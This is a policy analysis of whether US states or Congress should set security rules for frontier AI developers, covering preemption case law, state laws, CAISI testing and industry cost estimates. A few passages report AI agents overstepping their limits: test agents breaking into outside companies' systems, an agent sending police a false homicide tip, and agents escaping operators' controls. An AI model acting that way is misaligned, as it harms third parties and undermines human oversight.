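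The same is true of classified work. If someone stole a model from a system that a developer runs for the Pentagon, and a person died as a result, the developer would owe a state an incident report but could not include classified details. It could probably report the theft in general terms. If even the fact of the theft were classified, federal law would prevail. SB 53 already makes an exception for conflicts with federal contracts, and New York and Illinois would be wise to copy it.

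### What Congress may not order states to do

Congress could remove many of these uncertainties by passing a law, but the Constitution also limits how it may do so. In 1992, Congress barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey later repealed some of its bans, and sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey because Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not tell a state legislature which laws to pass or keep.

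The Court explained that a valid preemption law must impose duties on private parties or give them rights. It gave the example of airline deregulation, in which Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Although the statute addressed the states, it effectively gave airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to federal limits.

A moratorium that sets no federal standard is therefore open to challenge. The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at model development, in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If the final text banned states from crafting such laws, that ban would be close to the order the Court rejected in *Murphy*, and harder to defend than a ban on enforcing them against developers.

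*Murphy* would probably not protect state laws from a carefully written moratorium. Opponents could argue that even the second version regulates nobody, since it sets no federal rules in place of the state laws it blocks. Congress could answer by giving developers an explicit right to train models free of state restrictions. It has done something similar since 1998 by barring states from taxing internet access, without creating a federal tax in its place. The June draft was easier to defend in one respect, because it also required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

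*Murphy* and earlier cases also prevent Congress from ordering state officials to run a federal program. Congress could allow or pay California's Office of Emergency Services to collect incident reports under a federal law, but could not force it to.

### Which instruments are safest in court?

The table ranks the main instruments from the safest to the most exposed. It assumes that Congress passes no new law.

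| State instrument | Best legal objection | Prospects for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Security terms for products the state buys | The state is regulating, not buying | Strong |
| Negligence suits under general law | The verdict reaches conduct in other states | Strong |
| Basic protection for weights, such as RAND's SL1 to SL3 | Undue burden on commerce | Good |
| Confidential reports of thefts and other incidents | Compelled speech; government secrets | Good |
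| A published security plan | Compelled speech | Fair, pending the Ninth Circuit's ruling |
| Published assessments of catastrophic risk | Compelled opinion | Uncertain |
| Protection against top-priority state attacks, such as SL5 | Undue burden; conflict with federal secrecy rules | Doubtful |
| State approval before release | Restraint on speech; undue burden | Doubtful |
| Restrictions aimed at a named country | Interference with foreign policy | Poor |

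Purchasing terms rank first because the limits on burdening commerce do not apply when a state acts as an ordinary buyer or seller. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve the output of its own cement plant for its residents during a shortage. But a state loses this protection when it uses its contracts to punish conduct unrelated to what it buys. In 1986, the Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to deal with companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the policy amounted to regulation. A state should therefore ask a developer to secure the model the state is buying and make no demands about the developer's other models.

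The ranking gives legislators a reason to reconsider the existing laws. California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure partly because it seemed the mildest way to regulate, but a ruling for xAI could threaten those disclosure requirements without affecting a modest rule on access to model weights. A state that wants its law to survive could require a few basic protections directly, keep the details of incidents confidential, and include a clause that preserves the rest of the statute if a court strikes down the public assessments.

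## Are the risks and the expertise national?

Even where the Constitution lets a state set security standards, the federal government may be better placed to do so. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that states should not have to manage "significant national security risks" or conduct technical reviews that federal experts could do better. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, goes further in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He argues that regulating frontier models belongs exclusively to the national government, and that Congress's failure to act does not invite the states to step in. *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy*, published in The American Mind, a conservative publication, objects to letting any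 one state hold "the balance of U.S. national security in the palm of its hand".

They argue that harm crosses state lines, that the attackers include foreign governments, that testing requires classified knowledge, that few people know how to do it, and that no state should decide for the others. Some of these claims are much better supported than others, and a claim can be true without showing that states should stay out.

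### Harm that crosses state lines

The incidents of 2026 support the claim about state lines. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation nonprofit METR reported the next month. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face was based in New York, so the state with the most direct authority over the developer was not the victim's home state. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Local governments can be affected too. An AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

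A spillover is a cost or benefit of one state's rule that falls on people outside the state, and it can lead a state to do too little. In an invented example, a security standard would cost the developers in one state $100 million a year and cut the country's expected losses from attacks by $500 million, a net gain of $400 million. (Expected losses are the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability.) But if the state would suffer only 12 percent of the losses, roughly California's share of the US population, its residents would gain $60 million. If they also bore the whole cost, they would be $40 million worse off, and a legislature that cared only about them would reject the standard.

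A state with no developers may instead be tempted to set too strict a standard. Suppose it considers one that would cost developers $300 million and cut national losses by $200 million. The country would be $100 million worse off, but the state would bear hardly any of the cost.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | State with the developers | State with no developers |
|---|---|---|
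| Cost of the standard to developers | 100 | 300 |
| Reduction in national losses | 500 | 200 |
| Cost borne by the state's residents | 100 (all of it) | 3 (1 percent) |
| Benefit to the state's residents | 60 (12 percent) | 8 (4 percent) |
| Net result for the state | –40 | +5 |
| Net result for the country | +400 | –100 |

Congress can set a minimum if states do too little and a limit if they demand too much. Neither example supports removing a state's rule without replacing it. If the state with the developers adopted the $100 million standard anyway, and Congress blocked it without setting a standard of its own, the country would lose the $400 million.

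States have behaved only partly as this reasoning predicts. California has more of the leading developers than any other state, yet it was the first to regulate them. Its law, SB 53, costs them little, though, and Governor Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, although he gave other reasons. Illinois, where none of the leading developers has its headquarters, added the yearly audit that California's law lacks. One would expect this of a state that bears little of the cost of strict rules, but it doesn't prove that yearly audits are excessive.

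The arithmetic also exaggerates the conflict of interest, because a developer's shareholders and customers live all over the country. If residents of the developers' home state bore only $50 million of the $100 million cost, they would come out $10 million ahead, and their legislature would have reason to act. Congress has a similar problem, because someone could use a stolen American model against a hospital in Brazil, and Brazilians don't vote in US elections.

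### Foreign adversaries

An article in The American Mind cites a cyberattack, caught by Anthropic, in which a Chinese-run operation used the company's programming agent to try to steal information from about 30 companies. The article argues that AI models are national security infrastructure, and that 50 sets of state rules would hold back American developers while China's government imposes a single plan.

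Frazier also warned, in Governing's 2025 article *Why the Feds — Not the States — Should Take the Lead*, that fragmented regulation could create vulnerabilities for foreign adversaries to exploit. He did not describe one, and it is hard to think of one in the laws states have passed. A spy gains nothing from New York requiring an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. A developer might move its weights to a state with weaker rules, but the frontier laws apply to a company's practices wherever it keeps its servers, and abolishing the stricter rules would not help either.

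The attack on the 30 companies also shows how much security depends on the developer, whoever the attacker is. Anthropic caught the attack, and a rule requiring every developer to watch for such misuse would be useful whichever government wrote it. The states made Equifax improve its security without needing a foreign policy.

States cannot do much about the attacker, however. Only the federal government can impose sanctions on a foreign government or direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to find out who has the stolen weights, and it may learn of a planned attack before the developer does. Federal officials therefore need to hear about a theft quickly, but state law does not guarantee that they will. Under SB 53, California officials may pass an incident report to the federal government but do not have to. Congress could fix this by creating a federal reporting duty, and the states could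 keep theirs.

### Classified knowledge

Whether evaluators need classified knowledge depends on whether they are testing a model or inspecting a company. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, evaluators have to know which of its answers are right, and many of the right answers are secret. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, accordingly directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

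Inspecting a company usually requires less secret knowledge than testing its model does, except at the highest levels of protection. For example, the auditors that Illinois will require don't need to run a developer's model to check whether the developer follows its own security plan.

Not all model testing depends on government secrets, either. In October, the company Scale AI released a chemistry test developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. Experts assembled its 600 questions, which have both harmless and dangerous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Of the about 30 frontier models Scale tested, the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps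 the questions from developers so that they cannot train their models to pass. A state or a private auditor could also keep its test questions secret.

Some state officials hold federal security clearances, and a 2010 executive order set up a program for sharing classified information with state and local governments. But federal officials decide what to share. If they found that a model could disable water pumps, they would have to decide whether to warn the states whose utilities might be attacked. The June order does tell the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These tools could help them find their own weaknesses even if they never see the test results.

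### Who has the evaluators?

Lehane argues that testing frontier models takes expertise, resources and access "that no state can fully replicate". CAISI has better access to the models than any state does. In May 2026, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let evaluators see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals.

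But the center has a small budget. Congress gave NIST, its parent agency, $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from House members published by ARI (2026). The Associated Press reports that the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart. A loan from a federal technology fund raised the center's budget for the year to about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to expand the center. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. Representative Obernolte has put the need at close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

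NIST describes the center's teams as "small" on its careers page. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 such employees for a year and leave almost nothing for computing power.

Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials there could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The administration has also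 changed the center's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The public now learns less about what CAISI finds. The center has published evaluations before, including one of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing them. It still publishes guidance, but a state official may not be able to find out from CAISI whether a particular model it tested is dangerous.

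The state offices do a different job.

| | CAISI | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Main work | Tests models, writes voluntary guidance | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | Same as California; also registers developers and writes rules | Same as California; also registers developers and can request audit reports |
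| Does the law require developers to cooperate? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the office test models? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Source of money | Congress | State budget | Charges on large developers | Charges on large developers |
| Public reporting | Has stopped publishing test findings | Yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | Yearly summary from 2028 | Yearly summary from 2029 |

The federal office has expertise, but participation is voluntary. States can compel developers to report but have little expertise in frontier models. New York may be the best prepared, because its Department of Financial Services has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers since 2017. That experience should help its staff recognize a poor security plan, but not judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

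A state testing office would have more trouble finding evaluators than paying them. At IFP's rate, ten evaluators would cost $3.5 million a year, which a legislature could divide among five large developers at $700,000 each. But each new state office would compete with CAISI and the developers for the same people. A developer would also have to give every office access to a model without its usual safeguards, and a thief could try to steal the model through any of them. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous tests in one federal office, even if the administration runs it badly.

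States' lack of expertise is a weaker reason to keep them from requiring outside audits, because the auditor supplies the expertise and the state only has to check that the audit took place and was honest. But there may not be enough good auditors. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a private market for independent checks on frontier developers does not yet exist and that government must do the checking at first. Illinois's first audits are not due until January 2028, which gives the state some time, and a simple compliance audit takes less specialized skill than judging whether a model is safe. If Illinois later wanted auditors to make that judgment, it would face the same shortage as everyone else.

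### What federal testing requires

Federal testing is voluntary. The June order asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or approval. The testing process measures only models' hacking abilities, not whether they could help someone make a biological weapon, and the order sets no standard for how developers must guard model weights.

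The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, weeks after AI agents had breached outside companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It then decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that even US allies did not know whether they could be among the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

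The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which methods worry officials most. Its reason for hiding the deadlines or the criteria for choosing trusted partners is less clear. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, complained that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers or how the government reaches its conclusions. A state legislator deciding whether federal testing makes a state law unnecessary would lack the same information.

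Voluntary programs may involve more pressure than their written terms indicate. ARI reports that in June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". If so, federal officials can act faster than any state could, which matters when a model is about to be released. But developers cannot know in advance what officials will require, and a later administration could stop making such requests.

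The companies' promises to the White House are also voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described the commitment that leading developers made with the White House as a step toward self-regulation and largely welcomed it. After meeting with federal officials, the companies that signed September's accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. They want an independent committee, which will judge their compliance, to meet by January 31, 2027. The administration had not explained how it would monitor any of this when the Associated Press reported on the accord in November.

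Federal experts can still help a state that wants to regulate. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. They include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A developer that named these practices in its California security plan would be bound to follow them.

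### Deciding for the whole country

One version of the last objection concerns what a state controls. California's government does not approve developers' security plans, though the contributor to The American Mind, who concedes that SB 53 is tamer than it could have been, writes as though it does. Lehane likewise warns against states "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country", but he endorses the safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits that the three state laws together require. OpenAI has to comply with those laws, so it has an interest in keeping them mild. Still, his objection is to work that none of the three state offices does, so it is not an argument against the existing laws.

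Frazier's objection is about consent. People in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators, and he argues that no state should govern the others just because it has a large economy. He compares this to New York once charging fees to ships passing through its waters, one of the abuses that led to the Constitution. But those fees took money from outsiders, whereas in the invented example of the $100 million standard, people outside the state would receive $440 million of the $500 million benefit. They might reasonably want a say, but they would have little reason to object to the result.

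Frazier also argues that a developer can't follow each state's preferences, because training a separate frontier model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. This is a serious objection to a rule about what a model must or must not output, but a much weaker one to a rule about guarding weights, since a developer can train one model and secure its weights well enough to satisfy the strictest state. That security may still cost too much, depending on the rule.

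His least persuasive claim is that federal silence leaves states without power. The Constitution forbids states to coin money or make treaties whether or not Congress has acted, and it requires them to get Congress's consent before charging ships by tonnage, a rule that covers fees like those New York collected. But it contains no similar ban on state safety rules for dangerous technology. The national importance of AI security is an excellent reason for Congress to act, but it does not mean that states must wait until it does.

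The objection is strongest against a state order blocking a model's release. If California issued one, people everywhere would lose access to the model, and federal officials might know of an urgent reason to use it that they could not share with the state. None of the three state laws lets officials block a model because they consider it unsafe, and states should probably leave that power to the federal government.

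ARI accepts that cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control are clearly connected to national security, but it would let Congress displace state law on those subjects only narrowly, and only once a strong federal system is operating. Until then, where states impose no requirement, each developer decides how much protection is enough. According to ARI, all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years.

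## What is gained and lost when several states set standards?

If several states impose requirements, companies may face laws that differ from state to state. In early 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, complained that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills, as Hayden (2026) recounts in *Patchwork or Consensus?*. That January, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) told Congress that "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatened national security. But state laws burden a developer only if they apply to it, and a second law adds little burden if it requires the same things as the first.

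### How many state AI laws concern frontier models?

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. This much-quoted count includes no frontier laws. CCIA published it in November but took it from a list last updated on July 10, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December.

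A count for the full year shows a similar pattern. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports a total of 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Sixty-seven of the laws restrict deepfakes, and only 28 impose duties on private companies that build or use AI. Those 28 include the two frontier laws, but most are narrow. One, described in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), requires food-delivery apps to let customers reach a human.

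Other counts are similarly low. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, put 2.9 percent of the industry-related bills they tracked in a category for frontier and foundation models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that at most about 40 proposed bills a year matter for frontier development, and that most of those will fail. Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in the Trump White House, counted only a few dozen bills as substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). His estimate carries some weight because the administration he served wants to displace these laws.

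Hayden found that 33 of the 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 regulate developers or deployers, and that only 12 states passed those 33. He wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which favors state protections for children, and he drew partly on MultiState's data, so his count is not fully independent confirmation.

The volume of legislation is a bigger problem for companies that offer chatbots. Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 14 states with one party in full control enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Connecticut also enacted a broad AI law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA had asked the governor to veto it because it risked "creating a fragmented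 regulatory environment". A developer such as OpenAI has to follow chatbot laws as well as frontier laws, so removing the three frontier laws would leave the others in place.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the trade publication CFO Dive, but the estimate's arithmetic is a bigger problem than this potential conflict of interest.

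About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He cited a finding from CCIA's own research that workers using AI are 15 percent more productive, and assumed, without offering evidence, that national rules would increase the use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent gain, which is $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

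The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. He calculated the extra output for each year, which is about $660 billion in the final year, and assumed the government would collect 17.3 percent of it.

Wagener's estimate of $561 billion in extra revenue assumes that everything AI adds to the economy results from preemption. He compared a future with preemption, in which the economy gets the whole benefit of AI, with one in which it gets none. That comparison would make sense only if state laws kept AI from adding anything to national output for ten years. In his calculation about contracts, by contrast, workers already benefit from AI, and preemption increases its use by a fifth. If preemption raised output by only a fifth of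 the forecast gain, the extra revenue would fall to about $112 billion. The fifth is itself a guess.

The Penn Wharton group roughly estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and warned that any such projection was premature. Deficits and revenue differ, but it is hard to see how preemption could be worth more to the Treasury than AI itself. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab found that federal revenue in 2030 would change little if AI raises growth only slowly, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CCIA's table shows a gain of $47 billion that year.

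Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the savings at up to $269 billion. His estimate for contracts then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while his estimate for tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The later version used a more cautious forecast of AI's effect on the economy, but it let the yearly gain in output grow to about $660 billion, whereas the earlier one had counted the same $120 billion every year. Neither version depends on what any state law requires, and the revenue figure would be the same whether the states had enacted one law or a thousand. Wagener also left out any benefit of the laws, so his estimates would not include the losses avoided if a rule prevented a billion-dollar cyberattack.

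There appears to be no independent estimate of what frontier developers spend to comply with state laws. Suppose, for illustration, that each state law required five full-time employees at $300,000 a year each. Three such laws would cost a developer $4.5 million a year, or 0.9 percent of revenue for a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold. Fifty would cost $75 million, or 15 percent. That would be a serious burden for a new competitor, but less than 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion. The total would be much lower if the laws matched, since the same staff could prepare one plan for every state.

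Engine, a group that represents startups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a standard built around the largest models still affects the startups that build on them. The frontier laws put no duties on a startup that only uses someone else's model, so any effect would come through higher prices, delayed releases or stricter terms of use. That effect is probably small while the laws require little more than a published plan.

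### Duties that add up and duties that contradict

At the panel in Washington on December 1, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave a more useful example than the $600 billion. Keith reported that Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the collection or retention of the personal information they would need to do it. If a law restricted only retention, a website might be able to check a driver's license and delete the image at once. If the law also forbade collecting the license, the website would have to find another method or break one of the rules.

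State frontier AI laws have not yet imposed contradictory duties on developers. Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday morning that someone has used its model in a cyberattack that killed 60 people, and that no further danger is imminent. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, and California requires one within 15 days. If the developer reports to all three states by Thursday morning, it obeys all three laws. However, it loses the benefit of California's longer deadline and may have to report before it understands what happened.

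Suppose Illinois required developers to publish the number of employees who can reach the model weights, while New York required them to keep it secret because it would help a spy decide whom to recruit. No company could obey both. The real laws avoid this conflict by letting developers redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity.

In the table below, only the reporting deadlines come from actual laws.

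| One state's rule | Another state's rule | Can a developer obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident within 15 days | Report it within 72 hours | Yes, by reporting within 72 hours |
| Two employees must approve any copy of the weights | Hardware must limit how fast data can leave | Yes, by doing both |
| Keep customers' prompts for a year so that investigators can trace misuse | Delete prompts after 30 days | Yes, if each rule covers only the state's own residents |
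| Publish how many employees can reach the weights | Keep that number secret | No |
| Give an outside tester a copy of the weights | Let no copy leave the developer's own network | No |

A developer can comply with different states' rules on prompts by sorting its customers by state. Contradictory rules on weights would be worse than most conflicts, because a developer cannot follow Illinois's rule for some of a model's weights and New York's for the rest.

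Preemption does not automatically settle a contradiction between two states' laws, because neither law is superior to the other. A company would have to ask Congress for help or persuade a court that one of the laws burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Truckers won such a case in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks and Arkansas required straight ones, so a trailer could not legally cross both states without a change of equipment. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law.

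If two rules contradict each other, Congress could also override only those two. Adler asked critics of state AI laws to identify the contradictions rather than imply them by citing the number of bills. Contradictions are hard to find among the three frontier laws.

Schruers said that the main question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. He also worried that states would define AI products differently and that small companies would withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. These are reasonable concerns about AI law in general, but the frontier laws are among the least objectionable by his own test, because their definitions are nearly identical and their main duties fall only on large companies.

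### How one state's rule becomes national practice

A large state can change what companies do everywhere, even if no other state acts. A developer cannot easily give up its customers in California, and following one rule throughout the company often costs less than maintaining two systems. As long as no other state forbids what California requires, the developer has reason to follow California's rule everywhere.

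One state's standards can protect people in other states, but some duties do this better than others. If California required two employees to approve any copy of a model's weights, people in Ohio would get the same protection as people in California. Ohioans could also read a security plan that a developer published on its website to comply with California law. An incident report, however, goes only to the officials whom the law names, so Ohio's emergency managers might never see it. Ohio's attorney general also could not sue a developer for breaking its California plan.

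It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed so far, because the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before it took effect. The law made the promises in those frameworks enforceable, but it may not have made them stronger.

States also produce a common standard by copying each other. A study of 1,804 state and federal bills by the ACLU and Brown University's CNTR (2026) found that the bills often borrow and refine one another's language. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

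Copying between states has both weakened and strengthened the standard. New York gave up its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and adopted California's milder approach, while Illinois added a yearly audit. Another state that copied the text would probably also copy the gap that leaves most thefts of model weights unreported.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for letting states converge on a standard before Congress adopts it. Lehane, its global affairs chief, wrote in July that states could create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He warned that "policy creep" would otherwise produce a patchwork of laws that diverts developers' money from safety.

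Under this approach, states would lead on standards but keep their rules consistent with one another. If every legislature must copy California, New York and Illinois, none can try a stricter rule on model weights. Lehane wants states to remain "laboratories of democracy", but in areas beyond frontier safety, such as youth protection and AI education.

The company's June blueprint for Congress would go further. Congress would build on the three state laws, require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing office, and preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, examined the plan provision by provision and objected mainly to its sequence. Congress can remove state laws on the day it passes a statute, but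 the evaluation methods, the definitions and the pool of qualified auditors would take years to build. Until then, neither the state laws nor a working federal system would be in place.

Her comparison with cybersecurity law makes this worry realistic. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. If Congress preempted SB 53 and a similar delay followed, developers might have no binding duty to report anything for several years.

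Khan also notes that the existing building blocks do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. That is true of her full list, which includes voluntary commitments and a European code of practice, but much less true of the state laws. Her warning about influence over the rules is harder to answer. CAISI would develop its tests together with the companies it evaluates, and a single national standard gives industry only one set of officials to persuade. When several states set standards, industry has more officials to persuade, although New York's retreat suggests that this does not guarantee stronger rules.

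The blueprint is better than the state laws in one respect, because it lists "unauthorized access to sensitive model weights" among the incidents that companies should report, even if no one has been hurt. A national law based on it could close the gap that three legislatures copied. But a state could close it sooner by amending one definition, and developers would then have to report such access even if the other states did nothing.

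### States as laboratories

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill failed in February, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments can guide Congress. The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Experiments with AI security may not meet that condition. If a state required every developer to deposit a copy of its weights with a testing office, and a thief stole one of the copies, people in all fifty states would be in danger.

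This argument is strong against experiments that create a new way for attackers to get in, but weak against those that merely might not work. If Illinois's audits turn out to be useless, people in Ohio will be about as safe as before, unless Congress used the audits as a reason not to act.

A bigger difficulty is that the states may not learn much from one another. The same few companies are subject to all three frontier laws, so researchers can't compare states as they sometimes can when one raises its speed limit and its neighbor does not. If a developer improves its security in 2028, nobody will be able to say whether Illinois's audit, New York's regulators or fear of an attack was responsible. Officials will learn little even from the different reporting deadlines if developers report to everyone within 72 hours.

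States can still learn practical things, such as what an audit costs and whether enough qualified auditors exist. Fiefia said that Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits but worry about letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois would be the obvious place for them to look for evidence, but its first audits are not due until 2028, after Utah's next legislative session. Schruers argued that legislators must first decide what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His advice is sensible for states as well as for Congress.

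Published plans may also help attackers. A spy who reads that a developer inspects its access logs once a week knows how quickly to work. Redaction reduces the danger, but Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint allows it on grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests that developers file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, who could check what they had removed. But if three states each required a copy, attackers would have three more offices to target. One state could hold the full version for the others, or an auditor could inspect it at the developer's premises, as Illinois allows.

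### Speed and a backstop

The states have been faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws within ten months of one another, and Congress has enacted none. Fiefia criticized a proposal to block state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". None of the panelists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia doubted that it could do so within a year, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

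The states moved quickly partly because they asked for less. Legislators did not have to decide how secure a developer must be, which would have taken longer. They could add a specific requirement later, once they knew what the first plans contained.

State laws also remain in force when federal officials change their minds. The administration could end CAISI's voluntary testing without asking Congress, but developers would still have their duties under SB 53. States can retreat too, as Colorado did with its law on automated decisions, but the largest developers would be free of state frontier laws only if all three states with such laws retreated. If California's attorney general declined to pursue a developer that ignored its own plan, Illinois's might still sue once that state's duties take effect.

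However, states can preserve only the kinds of oversight they have. If CAISI stopped testing models, no state office could take its place.

Butler wants Congress to lead, starting by identifying the strongest state protections and matching them in federal law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. Companies would get more consistency without Congress having to override state law in advance, though their satisfaction would depend on how many states still required more than federal law. Keeping state laws in place would also provide a working alternative if a later administration neglected the federal one.

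### What voters want

Polls show strong support for government action but give little indication of which government should act. In October 2026, nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia said that the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats held this view. The University of Georgia interviewed 1,000 people for the poll, which has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points.

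In a national poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who favors stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

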